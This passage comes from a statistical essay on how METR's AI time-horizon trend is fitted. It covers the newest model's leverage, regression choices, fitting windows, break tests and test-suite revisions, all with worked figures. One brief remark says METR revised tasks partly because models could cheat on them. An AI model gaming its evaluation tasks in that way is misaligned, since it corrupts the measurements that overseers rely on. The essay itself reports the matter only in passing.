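| 870 minutes (first published) | +0.68 | +0.53 | 103 days | 0.96 |
| 719 minutes (corrected official figure) | +0.41 | +0.31 | 109 days | 0.48 |
| 500 minutes (same β for all models) | −0.12 | −0.09 | 124 days | 0.05 |
| 458 minutes (corrected for noisy task lengths) | −0.25 | −0.19 | 128 days | 0.21 |
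| 431 minutes (private tasks only) | −0.33 | −0.26 | 131 days | 0.35 |

Whether Opus 4.6 speeds up or slows down the trend depends on how METR scores it. The earlier line predicts 543 minutes, or about 9 hours, for day 346. A higher score shortens the doubling time and a lower one lengthens it. The official figure of 12 hours is above the prediction, but the better-supported estimate of about 8 hours is slightly below it. On that estimate, Opus 4.6 is no evidence of acceleration relative to the four earlier models.

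Chance alone could move the result further than the choice of method does. Cotra gave an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Refitting the line with the low end gives a doubling time of about 150 days, and refitting it with the high end gives about 70 days.

None of the five scores is surprising, either. The four earlier models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.34 doublings around their own line. The line's position on day 346 is also uncertain, so the standard error for predicting a new score there is 0.52 doublings. Even a score of 870 minutes is only 1.3 standard errors above the prediction. With so few models, a gap would have to exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. An outlier test can therefore miss a point that changes the slope by a sixth.

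More measurements near the end of the series reduce how far one point can tilt the line. GPT-5.2 came out on day 290, and its horizon was 394 minutes according to the blog post with the 49-day doubling time. Adding this measurement lowers the leverage of Opus 4.6 from 0.58 to 0.43. The doubling time then ranges from 106 to 129 days across the same five scores, instead of from 103 to 131.

### What extrapolation does to the error

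An error in the newest score raises or lowers the end of the line and also tilts it. The effect of the tilt grows with every year of the forecast. If the newest score is one doubling too high, a forecast for t years after that model's release will be too high by

L + t × (x_new − x̄)/Sxx

doublings. For ten models 0.2 years apart, a two-year forecast is off by 0.35 + 2 × 0.27, or about 0.9 doublings. After about 2.4 years, the error in the forecast is larger than the error in the score itself.

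The same error of one doubling moves a two-year forecast by 2.1 doublings in the five-model series, which covers less than a year, but by only about 0.23 doublings in the original series of 12 models over six years.

One year after Opus 4.6, the line with a score of 870 minutes gives a horizon of 140 hours, while the line with 431 minutes gives 54 hours. A twofold difference in the scores becomes a 2.6-fold difference in the forecasts.

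Kwa and colleagues compared errors in a trend's level with errors in its slope. They started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, horizons would reach one working month, or 167 hours, 4.8 years after o1's release. If the true horizons were all half as long, this would be delayed by only 0.6 years, but if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would be delayed by another 4.8 years. In a long forecast, an error in the newest score therefore does more harm by tilting the line than by shifting it.

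### Leaving the newest model out

The simplest check is to fit the line twice, with and without the newest model. In the five-model series, the doubling time is 120 days without Opus 4.6 and 109 days with its official score. An analyst who reports only 109 days leaves out that the entire difference comes from one measurement.

Going back one release shows how unstable a trend fitted to so few points is. With only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5, the doubling time is 95 days, and the line predicts 504 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR measured 320 minutes, and adding that point lengthens the doubling time to 120 days. Someone who refitted the line after each release would have seen progress slow down in November 2025 and speed up again in February 2026.

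Permanently leaving out the newest model, Opus 4.6, would waste information, because its distance from the average date gives it leverage but also makes it useful for estimating the slope. If all five scores were equally precise, dropping it would increase the standard error of the slope by 38%. But its score is much less precise than the others, so dropping it increases the standard error by only 17% after accounting for the width of each model's interval.

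A broader check drops models at random. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* removes a random 20% of the points, repeats this a few thousand times, and counts how often a line with a change of slope fits better than a straight one. Kwa and colleagues resampled their models with replacement in a sensitivity analysis of their forecast. With 12 models, each one is missing from about 35% of the samples.

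These methods show how much a result depends on which models are included. But the newest model is in 80% of the post's random samples, so a high success rate could still depend heavily on that model. Comparing the samples that contain it with those that don't would show how much it affects the result.

### Why robust regression doesn't help

Robust regression methods are designed to limit the effect of bad data. One standard version, Huber regression, counts small residuals by their square, as ordinary least squares does, but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so an extreme point pulls less strongly on the line.

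Reducing the weight of points with large residuals works well for a bad score in the middle of a series, where it has little leverage and its residual stays large. A bad score at the end of the series pulls the line close to itself, so its residual may stay too small for the method to reduce its weight.

Including Opus 4.6 in the five-model fit, at 870 minutes, reduces its distance from the line from 0.68 doublings to a residual of 0.29. Opus 4.5 has the largest residual, −0.44. With the usual settings, Huber regression starts to reduce a model's weight when its residual reaches about 0.57 doublings. None of the five residuals is that large, so Huber regression gives exactly the same doubling time as ordinary least squares, 103 days.

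A stricter setting would make matters worse, because it would reduce the weight of Opus 4.5 before that of Opus 4.6. Raising the score of Opus 4.6 by one doubling increases its residual by 0.42. It also raises the line at the date of Opus 4.5, which lowers that model's residual by 0.425. Opus 4.5 was already below the line, so its residual would have been larger in absolute size however high METR had scored Opus 4.6.

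Some robust methods do better against high-leverage points when there is plenty of data. Least trimmed squares fits a line to a majority of the points that lie close together along it and ignores the rest. If it keeps four of the five models here, it discards Opus 4.5 and keeps Opus 4.6 at 870 minutes. Opus 4.5 is the better measurement of the two, but it agrees less well with the other models. Without it, the doubling time falls to 94 days and Opus 4.6 lies almost exactly on the line.

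The Theil–Sen method draws a line through every pair of points and takes the median slope. One extreme score can't move that median without limit, but four of the ten pairs in this series include Opus 4.6, so its score can still shift the result. The doubling time ranges from 96 days if Opus 4.6 scores 870 minutes to 147 days if it scores 431, a wider range than with ordinary least squares.

With five points, a reader can't tell which of two neighbouring models has the wrong score from the chart alone, without examining the measurements.

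### Weighting each point by its precision

Weighted least squares uses that information directly. It chooses the line that minimizes

Σ wᵢ × (residualᵢ)², with wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of each model's score, in doublings. Converting the published intervals gives 0.44 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.37 for o3, 0.52 for GPT-5, 0.54 for Opus 4.5 and 0.93 for Opus 4.6. The score for o3 then gets more than six times as much weight as the score for Opus 4.6.

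Without Opus 4.6, the weighted doubling time is still 120 days. In the weighted fit, Opus 4.6 has a leverage of 0.30 instead of 0.58. If its standard deviation stays at 0.93 for every score, the results are as follows.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Ordinary fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|
| 870 minutes | 103 days | 111 days |
| 719 minutes | 109 days | 115 days |
| 458 minutes | 128 days | 125 days |
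| 431 minutes | 131 days | 126 days |

Weighting halves the effect of the choice of score on the slope, but it doesn't remove bias. If 719 minutes is too high, the weighted line still moves in the wrong direction, so the analyst has to correct the score before weighting it.

The weights above also assume that all the scatter around the trend comes from measurement error. Even perfectly measured models wouldn't lie exactly on a line, since some releases are larger advances than others. To allow for this, the analyst adds the variance of the real scatter, τ², to each model's measurement variance:

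wᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + τ²)

If τ is 0.5 doublings, o3 gets about three times as much weight as Opus 4.6 instead of six. The larger the real scatter, the closer the weighted fit comes to the ordinary one. We can't estimate τ very precisely from a few models, so it makes sense to try several values.

Weighting makes the trend line more stable, but also slower to reflect a real acceleration in progress. Intervals tend to be widest for the most capable models, which are usually the newest, so a weighted fit gives little weight to the models that would show a recent change.

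Kwa and colleagues report that the trend for the whole series, from 2019 to 2025, is not sensitive to the choice between weighted and ordinary least squares. This is partly because the newest models have low leverage. A one-doubling error in o3's score can change the doubling time by only a few days, so giving o3 less weight can't change it much either. The finding doesn't carry over to a series that covers a single year and ends with a poorly measured model. In that case, weighting changes the doubling time by several days even with the official score.

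## Choosing which models, years and test versions enter the fit

When METR released TH1.1 in January 2026, it published three estimates of the doubling time that differed only in the fitting window, the span of release dates whose models enter the fit. The doubling time was 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. All three fits ended with the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, at the same score.

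### How far back to start

The last column below starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes and extends each trend by a year.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Doublings a year | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 93 hours |

The 2019 figure mixes test versions. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold to run on TH1.1, so METR kept their old TH1 horizons.

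A longer window gives a more stable slope. If models come out at regular intervals, halving the window also halves the number of models, so the standard error of the slope grows by a factor of about 2.8 and the last model's leverage roughly doubles.

But a long window is slow to register a real change of pace. Suppose the pace changes after a fraction c of the window has passed. With evenly spaced models, the fitted slope moves from the old pace towards the new one by only

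(1 − c)² × (1 + 2c)

of the difference. If progress speeds up from two doublings a year to four, and only the last quarter of the window is at the new pace, the fitted slope is 2.3. That is a doubling time of 158 days, when the current one is 91.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argued for starting the fit in 2024. METR's original report had suggested that progress might have sped up that year, but it had only six data points. Using TH1.1, the post put the doubling time at about four months for 2024 and 2025 together and three months for 2025 alone. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. The post attributed the speedup to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this stage took up a sizable share of computing budgets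 and could no longer grow so quickly. On that view, a fit starting in 2024 describes recent progress well but is a poor basis for a long forecast.

The main argument against a 2024 start comes from Fithian, who found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. On TH1.1, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025. A fit that starts in 2024 therefore covers nearly all of the range where the horizon was easiest to double. The four models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 are all above that range, and their doubling time is 120 days, longer than METR's 89 days since 2024 and the post's three months for 2025. However, four models are too few to settle the matter.

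A single new measurement as imprecise as the one for Opus 4.6 is almost no help in choosing a window. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. Starting from 320 minutes, the three trends predict 414, 471 and 566 minutes for that date. The better-supported estimate for Opus 4.6, about 500 minutes, falls between the last two, and the model's official interval of 5.3 to 66 hours covers all three.

A year of measurements is more informative. By November 2026, recent models had reached tasks of about a working week, or 40 hours. That is twice what the 196-day trend predicts and within the range of the other two. The comparison is rough because the tasks had changed by then, but it favours the windows from 2023 and 2024 for forecasts of about a year.

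METR's published intervals don't cover the choice of models, years and test versions. For example, the interval of 107 to 161 days for the 2023 window comes from bootstrap redraws that all keep the same models and starting year.

### A line through two points

The shortest possible window contains two models. *AGI Progress Journal* calculated its doubling time of 49 days from two models released 56 days apart. A line fitted to two points passes exactly through both, so each point has a leverage of 1, and the residuals are zero even if a score is bad.

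The standard error of a two-point slope is

√(s₁² + s₂²) / Δt

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two scores, in doublings, and Δt is the time between the releases. For Opus 4.6, s is 0.93. GPT-5.2's horizon was close to that of Opus 4.5, so the latter's 0.54 is a reasonable stand-in. The square root is then 1.08 doublings.

With the corrected score of 719 minutes, the horizon grew by 0.87 doublings in the 56 days between the two models. The 95% range runs from −1.2 to +3.0 doublings, which is anything from halving every 45 days to doubling every 19 days. Zero growth is well inside the range with either this score or the first published score of 870 minutes.

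This calculation treats the two errors as independent, although they are partly shared because both models attempted the same tasks. The range would exclude zero only if the correlation between the errors exceeded about 0.95. Because the range includes zero, the doubling time has no finite upper limit, which is another reason to do such calculations with slopes.

Doubling times estimated from only two models also vary widely. The doubling time was 50 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, 137 days from o3 to GPT-5, 188 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, 57 days from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.2, and 49 days from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6 as first published. The pace of AI research is unlikely to have slowed by a factor of almost four and then sped up by as much within a year. If two models' results have errors as large as those for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, their releases would have to be about two years apart to determine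 the slope to within one doubling a year.

Choosing a different model or success rate would also have erased most of the surprise. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6, and METR first estimated GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon at 390 minutes, against 394 for GPT-5.2. A line between the two OpenAI models shows no growth. According to a commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% success was close to the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. One would expect this if the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 was too flat.

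### Testing for a break

An analyst can also keep the long series and allow the line to change slope at one date, called a breakpoint. This uses all the models, but the analyst has to find the date, and searching for it makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real change.

The gap between o3 and the long-run trend was an early sign of a break in METR's series. Kwa and colleagues put the probability of the gap arising by chance (its p-value) at 0.006. The finding held when they scored tasks on a continuous scale instead of as success or failure. A fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, compared with 207 days for the whole series.

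How strongly the p-value of 0.006 counts as evidence that o3 is off trend depends on why o3 was tested. If an analyst looked at all 12 models and tested only the one furthest from the line, the probability of getting a p-value of 0.006 or lower by chance would be 1 − 0.994¹², or about 7%, assuming the 12 tests were independent. But o3 was the newest model, and an analyst could naturally ask whether the newest model is on trend before seeing its score. The published figure is therefore closer to the truth than 7%.

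A high score for o3 could still have meant a change in the trend's slope, a one-off jump or a test suite that happened to suit that model. Kwa and colleagues suggested only that the trend might be faster in 2024 and early 2025. Later models supported this suggestion. The doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 was well under 207 days, and most of those scores came out after the suggestion.

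#### The penalty for searching

Searching for the date when a trend changed is a larger version of the same problem. Even if the trend never changed, random scatter will always make two lines fit better than one at some date. If an analyst picks the best date from the chart and then tests it as though it had been fixed in advance, the p-value will be too small.

A test for a break needs a higher threshold when the analyst searches for the break date. For a change in one coefficient at a date chosen in advance, the usual test statistic must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. If the analyst tries every date except those in the first and last 15% of the series, the largest statistic must exceed about 8.7. At a date chosen in advance, a value that high would have a p-value of about 0.003. An analyst who searches but keeps the threshold of 3.84 will find a break in roughly a third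 of series that have none.

Those thresholds assume a long series without a strong trend. For a dozen or so models on a rising line, simulation is safer:

1. Fit one straight line to the real scores and estimate the scatter around it.
2. Generate several thousand artificial series from that line, with the same release dates and the same scatter but no break.
3. Search each series for its best breakpoint, using the same rules as for the real data, and record how much the break improves the fit.
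4. Count how often an artificial series improves by at least as much as the real one. That share is the p-value.

The rules should require at least three models on each side of a break in the trend. Otherwise the search for a break can place it just before the newest model and draw a separate line to that model, which repeats the mistake of drawing a trend from two points. Under this rule, a new model can only add to the evidence for a break that earlier models already suggest.

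#### The break in early 2024

A later refit of METR's data allowed the trend line to change slope once. It put the change in early 2024, after which the line was more than seven times as steep. The refit compared this broken line with a straight one by stacking, which weights models by how well their combination predicts data left out of the fit. The broken line got 64% of the weight. The data science undergraduate who ran the refit noted that the two models fitted almost equally well and called the result a lean towards the broken line.

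Readers should also be cautious about the size of that break, because the choice of tasks can produce one at about the same date. GPT-4's horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for the March 2023 version to 8.5 minutes for the November version on TH1, but only from 3.5 to 3.6 minutes on TH1.1. The revision removed almost all the growth during 2023 and made the later rise look more abrupt.

The ECI gives better support for a break because it comes from outside METR's series. It also shows one in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An analyst who takes the break date from a second set of benchmarks, or from a known change in how developers train models, hasn't searched METR's horizons for it, so the fit needs no search penalty. However, the two series cover many of the same models, so an unusual run of releases would affect both.

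### The faster pace at Anthropic

METR looked for a more recent change in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, held about fifteen interviews and examined scores for released and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

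The public part is based on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent slope is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

A result includes the dates it compares, which are easy to leave out. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That earlier point was November 2025, and the faster period had already begun by then, according to METR's dating.

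#### The choice of baseline

An analyst can double the ratio of a recent slope to an earlier one by doubling the recent slope or halving the earlier one. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

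nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers a third. The ECI frontier roughly doubled its slope in mid-to-late 2024, but almost entirely because of OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, and had a similar one in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, so Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 covers a period when Anthropic was still on the old trend and OpenAI had mostly moved to the new one. That would explain why the ratio is higher for Anthropic alone than for all developers together. It would also make a further doubling less likely than if AI systems were speeding up their own development.

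#### The last few models

The estimate also depends on a handful of recent models. Adding newer internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). With public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off step and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

A step can look much like a change of slope. If the pace is the same before and after a step of J points in the middle of a T-year window, a straight line fitted to the window is too steep by about 1.5 × J/T points a year. Mythos Preview came out roughly midway between October 2025 and October 2026, so a five-point step at its release would add about 7.5 points a year to the slope fitted over that window. An unchanged pace of 15 points a year would then appear 1.5 times as fast. A nine-point step would produce the whole factor of 1.9.

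Later models can show whether Mythos Preview was only a step, because they would then climb at the old pace of about 15 points a year. dprkay redrew METR's chart with different subsets of models and found a slope of 27 to 29 points a year for the Mythos line. A step at Mythos also fitted well, but only with a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the faster period ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview made the later slope 1.69 times the earlier one. Leaving out the Mythos models raised the recent slope to 34.8 points a year. dprkay guessed that the pace had reached about twice the old rate only recently and had been nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026.

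Some acceleration since late 2025 looks likely, since even the lowest of METR's variants is above 1 and the internal models continue the rise. The factor of two is less certain. The all-developer figure, the fits with a step and the main estimate all fall between 1.4 and 1.9.

Internal models have no public release date, so an analyst has to choose how to date them. If the analyst dates them by when training finished but dates public models by their announcement, the internal models appear earlier on the chart. At 29 points a year, an eight-week difference equals 4.5 points, all at the most recent end of the trend line.

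The same difficulty affects the newest AECI score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, presents Anthropic's data on pretraining, the first stage of training. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) notes that the article mentions an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. A commenter replied that this was on trend. The 6.9-point gap equals about three months of progress at the recent pace, or five and a half at the old one. The score can therefore support either pace, depending on how many months ahead of Fable 5.2 the analyst assumes the internal model to be.

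### Which models count as the frontier

METR fits its headline trend only to models that set a record, which makes sense if the question is what the best available AI can do. But a model can set a record because it is better or because measurement error raised its score, and the fit includes both kinds.

Suppose several models with the same true horizon are released together, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of s. On average, the highest score is above the true value by 0.56s with two models, 0.85s with three and 1.16s with five. If s is 0.54 doublings, as for Opus 4.5, picking the higher of two scores overstates the horizon by an average of 0.30 doublings, or 23%. If s is 0.93, as for Opus 4.6, it overstates the horizon by 0.52 doublings, or 44%. The real bias is smaller because the models are tested on the same tasks, so a lucky set of tasks raises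 all their scores.

The bias is probably larger at the end of the series, where the errors are larger, so it makes the trend look steeper. A constant bias would raise the whole line without changing its slope. A lucky record also keeps a better, later model out of the fit if that model gets an ordinary score that falls just short of the record.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both came out on 5 February 2026, with first published horizons of 870 and 390 minutes. The rule keeps only Opus 4.6, which implies a doubling time of 49 days from GPT-5.2. Using the geometric mean of the two horizons, 582 minutes, would raise that to 99 days. The mean is a poor measure of the frontier, since the two models' horizons may really differ by a factor of two, but it shows how much the 49-day estimate depends on keeping only the higher result.

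One remedy is to choose models before their results arrive, using a criterion other than score, such as each developer's most expensive general model. The line then describes flagship models rather than record-setters, and lucky scores don't affect which models are included. Another is to fit every model that was near the frontier and check whether the slope agrees with the slope for record-setters alone.

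#### Models nobody measured

A selection rule can only choose among models that have scores. On its results page, METR warns readers not to assume the list includes all of the most capable models. METR has limited capacity, gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks from autonomous AI, and sometimes measures a model out of curiosity. It publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in.

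Gaps in which models METR measures can bias the trend in either direction. If METR skips a model that would have set a record, a weaker model released later may count as a record-setter, pulling down the end of the line. If it skips ordinary releases and measures those that seem remarkable, the chart includes the jumps but omits the small steps between them. The requirement for a reliable estimate matters most near the test ceiling, because the strongest models are the hardest to measure. An analyst should list the missing releases beside the trend and, where another index such as the ECI covers them, check whether any would probably have held the record.

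### When the test itself changes

The estimated doubling time can also change without a new model release. When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR described this as 20% faster progress, but 20% is the reduction in the doubling time. The rate of progress rose by 26%, from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8.

METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring was faulty or models could cheat. The number of tasks longer than eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though people had made timed attempts at only five of them. The new suite gave these horizons for models released since 2023:

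| Model | TH1, minutes | TH1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes without any change to the model. People who judged the pace of AI progress by the August 2025 estimate were using a number 0.63 doublings lower than METR's current one. The new estimate is within the original interval of 68 to 281 minutes.

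METR also moved to different software for running the tests. On the original tasks alone, the move raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered the estimate for o3 from 94 to 78. METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to the software.

The two versions were fitted to slightly different sets of models, but that explains little of the new doubling time. Fitting the six models in the table other than Opus 4, which never held the record, gives a doubling time of 172 days with the TH1 scores and 137 with the TH1.1 scores. This is almost the same proportional change that METR found. Revised scores for the two three-year-old GPT-4 versions account for about 73% of the increase in slope, compared with 16% for GPT-5 and 5% for Opus 4.5, the newest model.

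The doubling time for the trend from 2019 stayed at about 196 days, because the GPT-4 models are near the middle of that series, where lower scores have little effect on the slope. The points now follow a straight line slightly less closely. Part of that may be an artefact of joining the two suites, since METR lowered the GPT-4 scores but kept the earlier models at their TH1 values.

Mixing versions can also make a new model look more important than it is. After Opus 4.6, *AGI Progress Journal* reported that METR's doubling time since 2023 had dropped by 43 days, from 165 to 123. But the 165-day figure came from TH1, and the change of suite accounts for 34 of the 43 days. All the models METR added in February together account for the other eight or so.

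#### Joining TH2 to the earlier suites

The analyst next joins TH1.1 to TH2, the suite with longer tasks that METR introduced in November 2026. To link the two suites, the analyst takes each model scored on both and calculates the difference between its two scores in doublings, then checks whether the difference is the same for weak and strong models.

Subtracting the average difference between test versions from every score isn't enough, as the previous revision shows. Across the seven models in the table, TH1.1 lowered horizons by only 0.06 doublings on average, but it lowered the two GPT-4 versions by 0.93 and raised the five later models by 0.30. Subtracting the average would have left the whole change of slope in place. When the difference grows with ability, the analyst has to fit a line to it, or fit the trend only to models with TH2 scores and accept a shorter window.

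TH1.1 scores near the suite's ceiling are a weak basis for comparison with TH2. If a model scores far higher on TH2, the new tasks may be easier for their length, or TH1.1's tasks may have been too short to measure the model. For this reason, Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots beside the horizons, especially when a suite adds longer tasks. The plots show whether success still falls with task length as the method assumes.

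The worst option is to add the newest model's TH2 score to a line fitted to TH1.1 scores. Suppose TH2 raises strong models' horizons by 0.3 doublings, as TH1.1 did on average for the five later models in the table. In the five-model series that ends with Opus 4.6, each doubling of the last score raises the slope by 0.77 doublings a year. If the last model were exactly on trend, measuring it on TH2 would therefore shorten the doubling time from 120 days to 112.

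## Deciding whether the trend has started to bend upwards

If a trend is bending upwards, its doubling time keeps shrinking. It therefore reaches distant milestones much earlier than a trend that changes slope once and has a constant doubling time before and after the change. The two can look alike for years, and in a short series the newest model's result can determine which one seems to fit.

### The candidate curves

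Five curves come up most often in arguments about METR's data. In the table, H is the time horizon and t is the date in years.

| Curve | Formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | log₂ H = a + bt | 1/b, constant |
| Quadratic in logs | log₂ H = a + bt + ct² | 1/(b + 2ct) |
| Double exponential | log₂ H = a + m·e^(rt) | shrinks by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | H = A/(t₁ − t)^q | 0.69 × (t₁ − t)/q, reaching zero at t₁ |
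| Sigmoid | H = C/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | starts at 0.69/k and keeps growing |

The quadratic is the easiest to test because one number, c, measures the whole bend. The pace, in doublings per year, rises by 2c each year, and if c is zero the curve is a straight line. A double exponential eventually exceeds any quadratic but stays finite at every date, while a hyperbola becomes infinite on the date t₁.

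If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon follows a hyperbola with q = 6.6. When q is large and t₁ is far away, the doubling time hardly changes over the length of the chart, so the hyperbola is almost an exponential.

A sigmoid is the only curve here that must bend downwards on a logarithmic scale. It starts as an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling, C. Its inflection point, t₀, is the date when the horizon grows fastest, in hours per year. On that date, the horizon is half the ceiling and the doubling time is twice what it was at the start.

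### How the last model controls the bend

A bend shows up mostly at the ends of a series, so the last model has even more leverage over a curve than over a line. For n equally spaced models, adding the ct² term raises the last model's leverage by

5(n − 1)(n − 2)/(n(n + 1)(n + 2))

The last two columns below show how much the fitted pace at the last model's release date changes, in doublings per year, if that model's score rises by one doubling. The models are released 0.2 years apart.

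| Models in the fit | Leverage, straight line | Leverage, quadratic | Change in pace, straight line | Change in pace, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.38 |

A quadratic fitted to five models will pass close to the last score almost regardless of what that score is. Including the last score in the fit removes 89% of the gap between it and the curve fitted to the four earlier models, so the remaining residual is nearly useless as a check.

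The effect appears in real data. Opus 4.6 has a leverage of 0.85 in a quadratic fit to the five models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time, straight line | Doubling time at release, quadratic | Direction of the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 870 minutes (first published) | 103 days | 89 days | upwards |
| 719 minutes (corrected official figure) | 109 days | 114 days | almost straight |
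| 500 minutes (same β for all models) | 124 days | about 250 days | downwards |
| 431 minutes (private tasks only) | 131 days | about 500 days | downwards |

The choice of score changes the doubling time from the straight-line fit by about a quarter, but changes the one from the quadratic fit by a factor of more than five. Only the first published score, which METR has since withdrawn, makes the trend bend upwards. Growth was slowing across the earlier models, so reversing the bend takes a very high final score.

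More models make a bend much easier to detect, provided they also cover more time. Suppose the pace rises by one doubling per year every year, and models scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. With ten models over 1.8 years, the standard error of the estimated rise is 1.1, which is too large to distinguish the rise from zero. With 20 models over 3.8 years, the standard error falls to 0.19 and the bend is clear.

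### Reasons to expect a bend

A fully general AI would have an infinite horizon, because it could complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50%, however long the task is. Horizons must therefore have grown faster than exponentially by the time anyone builds such a system.

Even so, METR fitted a straight line. It had only 12 frontier models, and the line already explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms of their horizons. METR expected a curve with more parameters to overfit, meaning that it would fit the noise in those 12 scores and predict new ones worse. The argument for an infinite horizon doesn't include a date, so we can't use it to tell whether the bend should already be visible.

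ryan_greenblatt expected a bend eventually but thought it was unlikely to matter much before models could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. One reason was that people seem to become fully general at tasks of a few months. Someone who can manage those already has the skills for a project of several years, whereas the skills for a one-day task aren't enough for a project of several months. ryan_greenblatt put the probability of a strong early bend at 10% to 15%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, put it at about 35%. They defined it as average doubling times half as long as the 170 days that ryan_greenblatt expected, or 85 days. METR's estimate of about 110 days in November 2026 falls between the two.

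The post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people also fail more often on longer tasks, which is a problem for the idea of an infinite horizon. In METR's data, the human testers had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, and extending their curve gives a success rate of about 3% on month-long tasks. An AI as reliable as those testers would therefore have a finite 50% horizon. METR considers this a weak baseline because the testers had little incentive to finish long tasks.

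The post therefore uses a different measure, the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the human testers. This does become infinite once a model's success rate falls no faster than theirs as tasks get longer. Opus 4.5 had almost reached that point, with a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days earlier. But if people could complete 16-hour tasks 50% of the time, instead of the 22% on METR's fitted curve, the figure for Opus 4.5 would fall to 36 minutes. The measure is too sensitive to this one assumption to be a good guide to when the trend will bend, though it shows how much the trend's expected shape depends on what the chart measures.

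There is also a simple mechanism that produces a plain exponential. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats a task as a chain of n independent steps, each with an error rate of ε. The model completes the whole chain half the time when (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.5, so

n ≈ 0.69/ε

At an error rate of 1%, the model can manage about 69 steps, and at 0.5% about 138. The error rate typically falls as a power law in computing power, which has grown exponentially, so the error rate halves, and the horizon doubles, at regular intervals. On this account, the trend bends upwards only if errors start to fall faster, for example because AI systems speed up research. Independence between steps is a strong assumption, since a model that notices and repairs its mistakes can make many of them and still finish the task.

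### Fitting in hours or in logarithms

After METR published GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, a post on LessWrong reported that a hyperbola fitted METR's data much better than an exponential. The hyperbolic fits implied that the horizon would become infinite in November 2025 with q = 1, May 2026 with q = 2 and November 2026 with q = 3.

Another user checked the code and found that the post had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and had then compared the squared errors in raw units.

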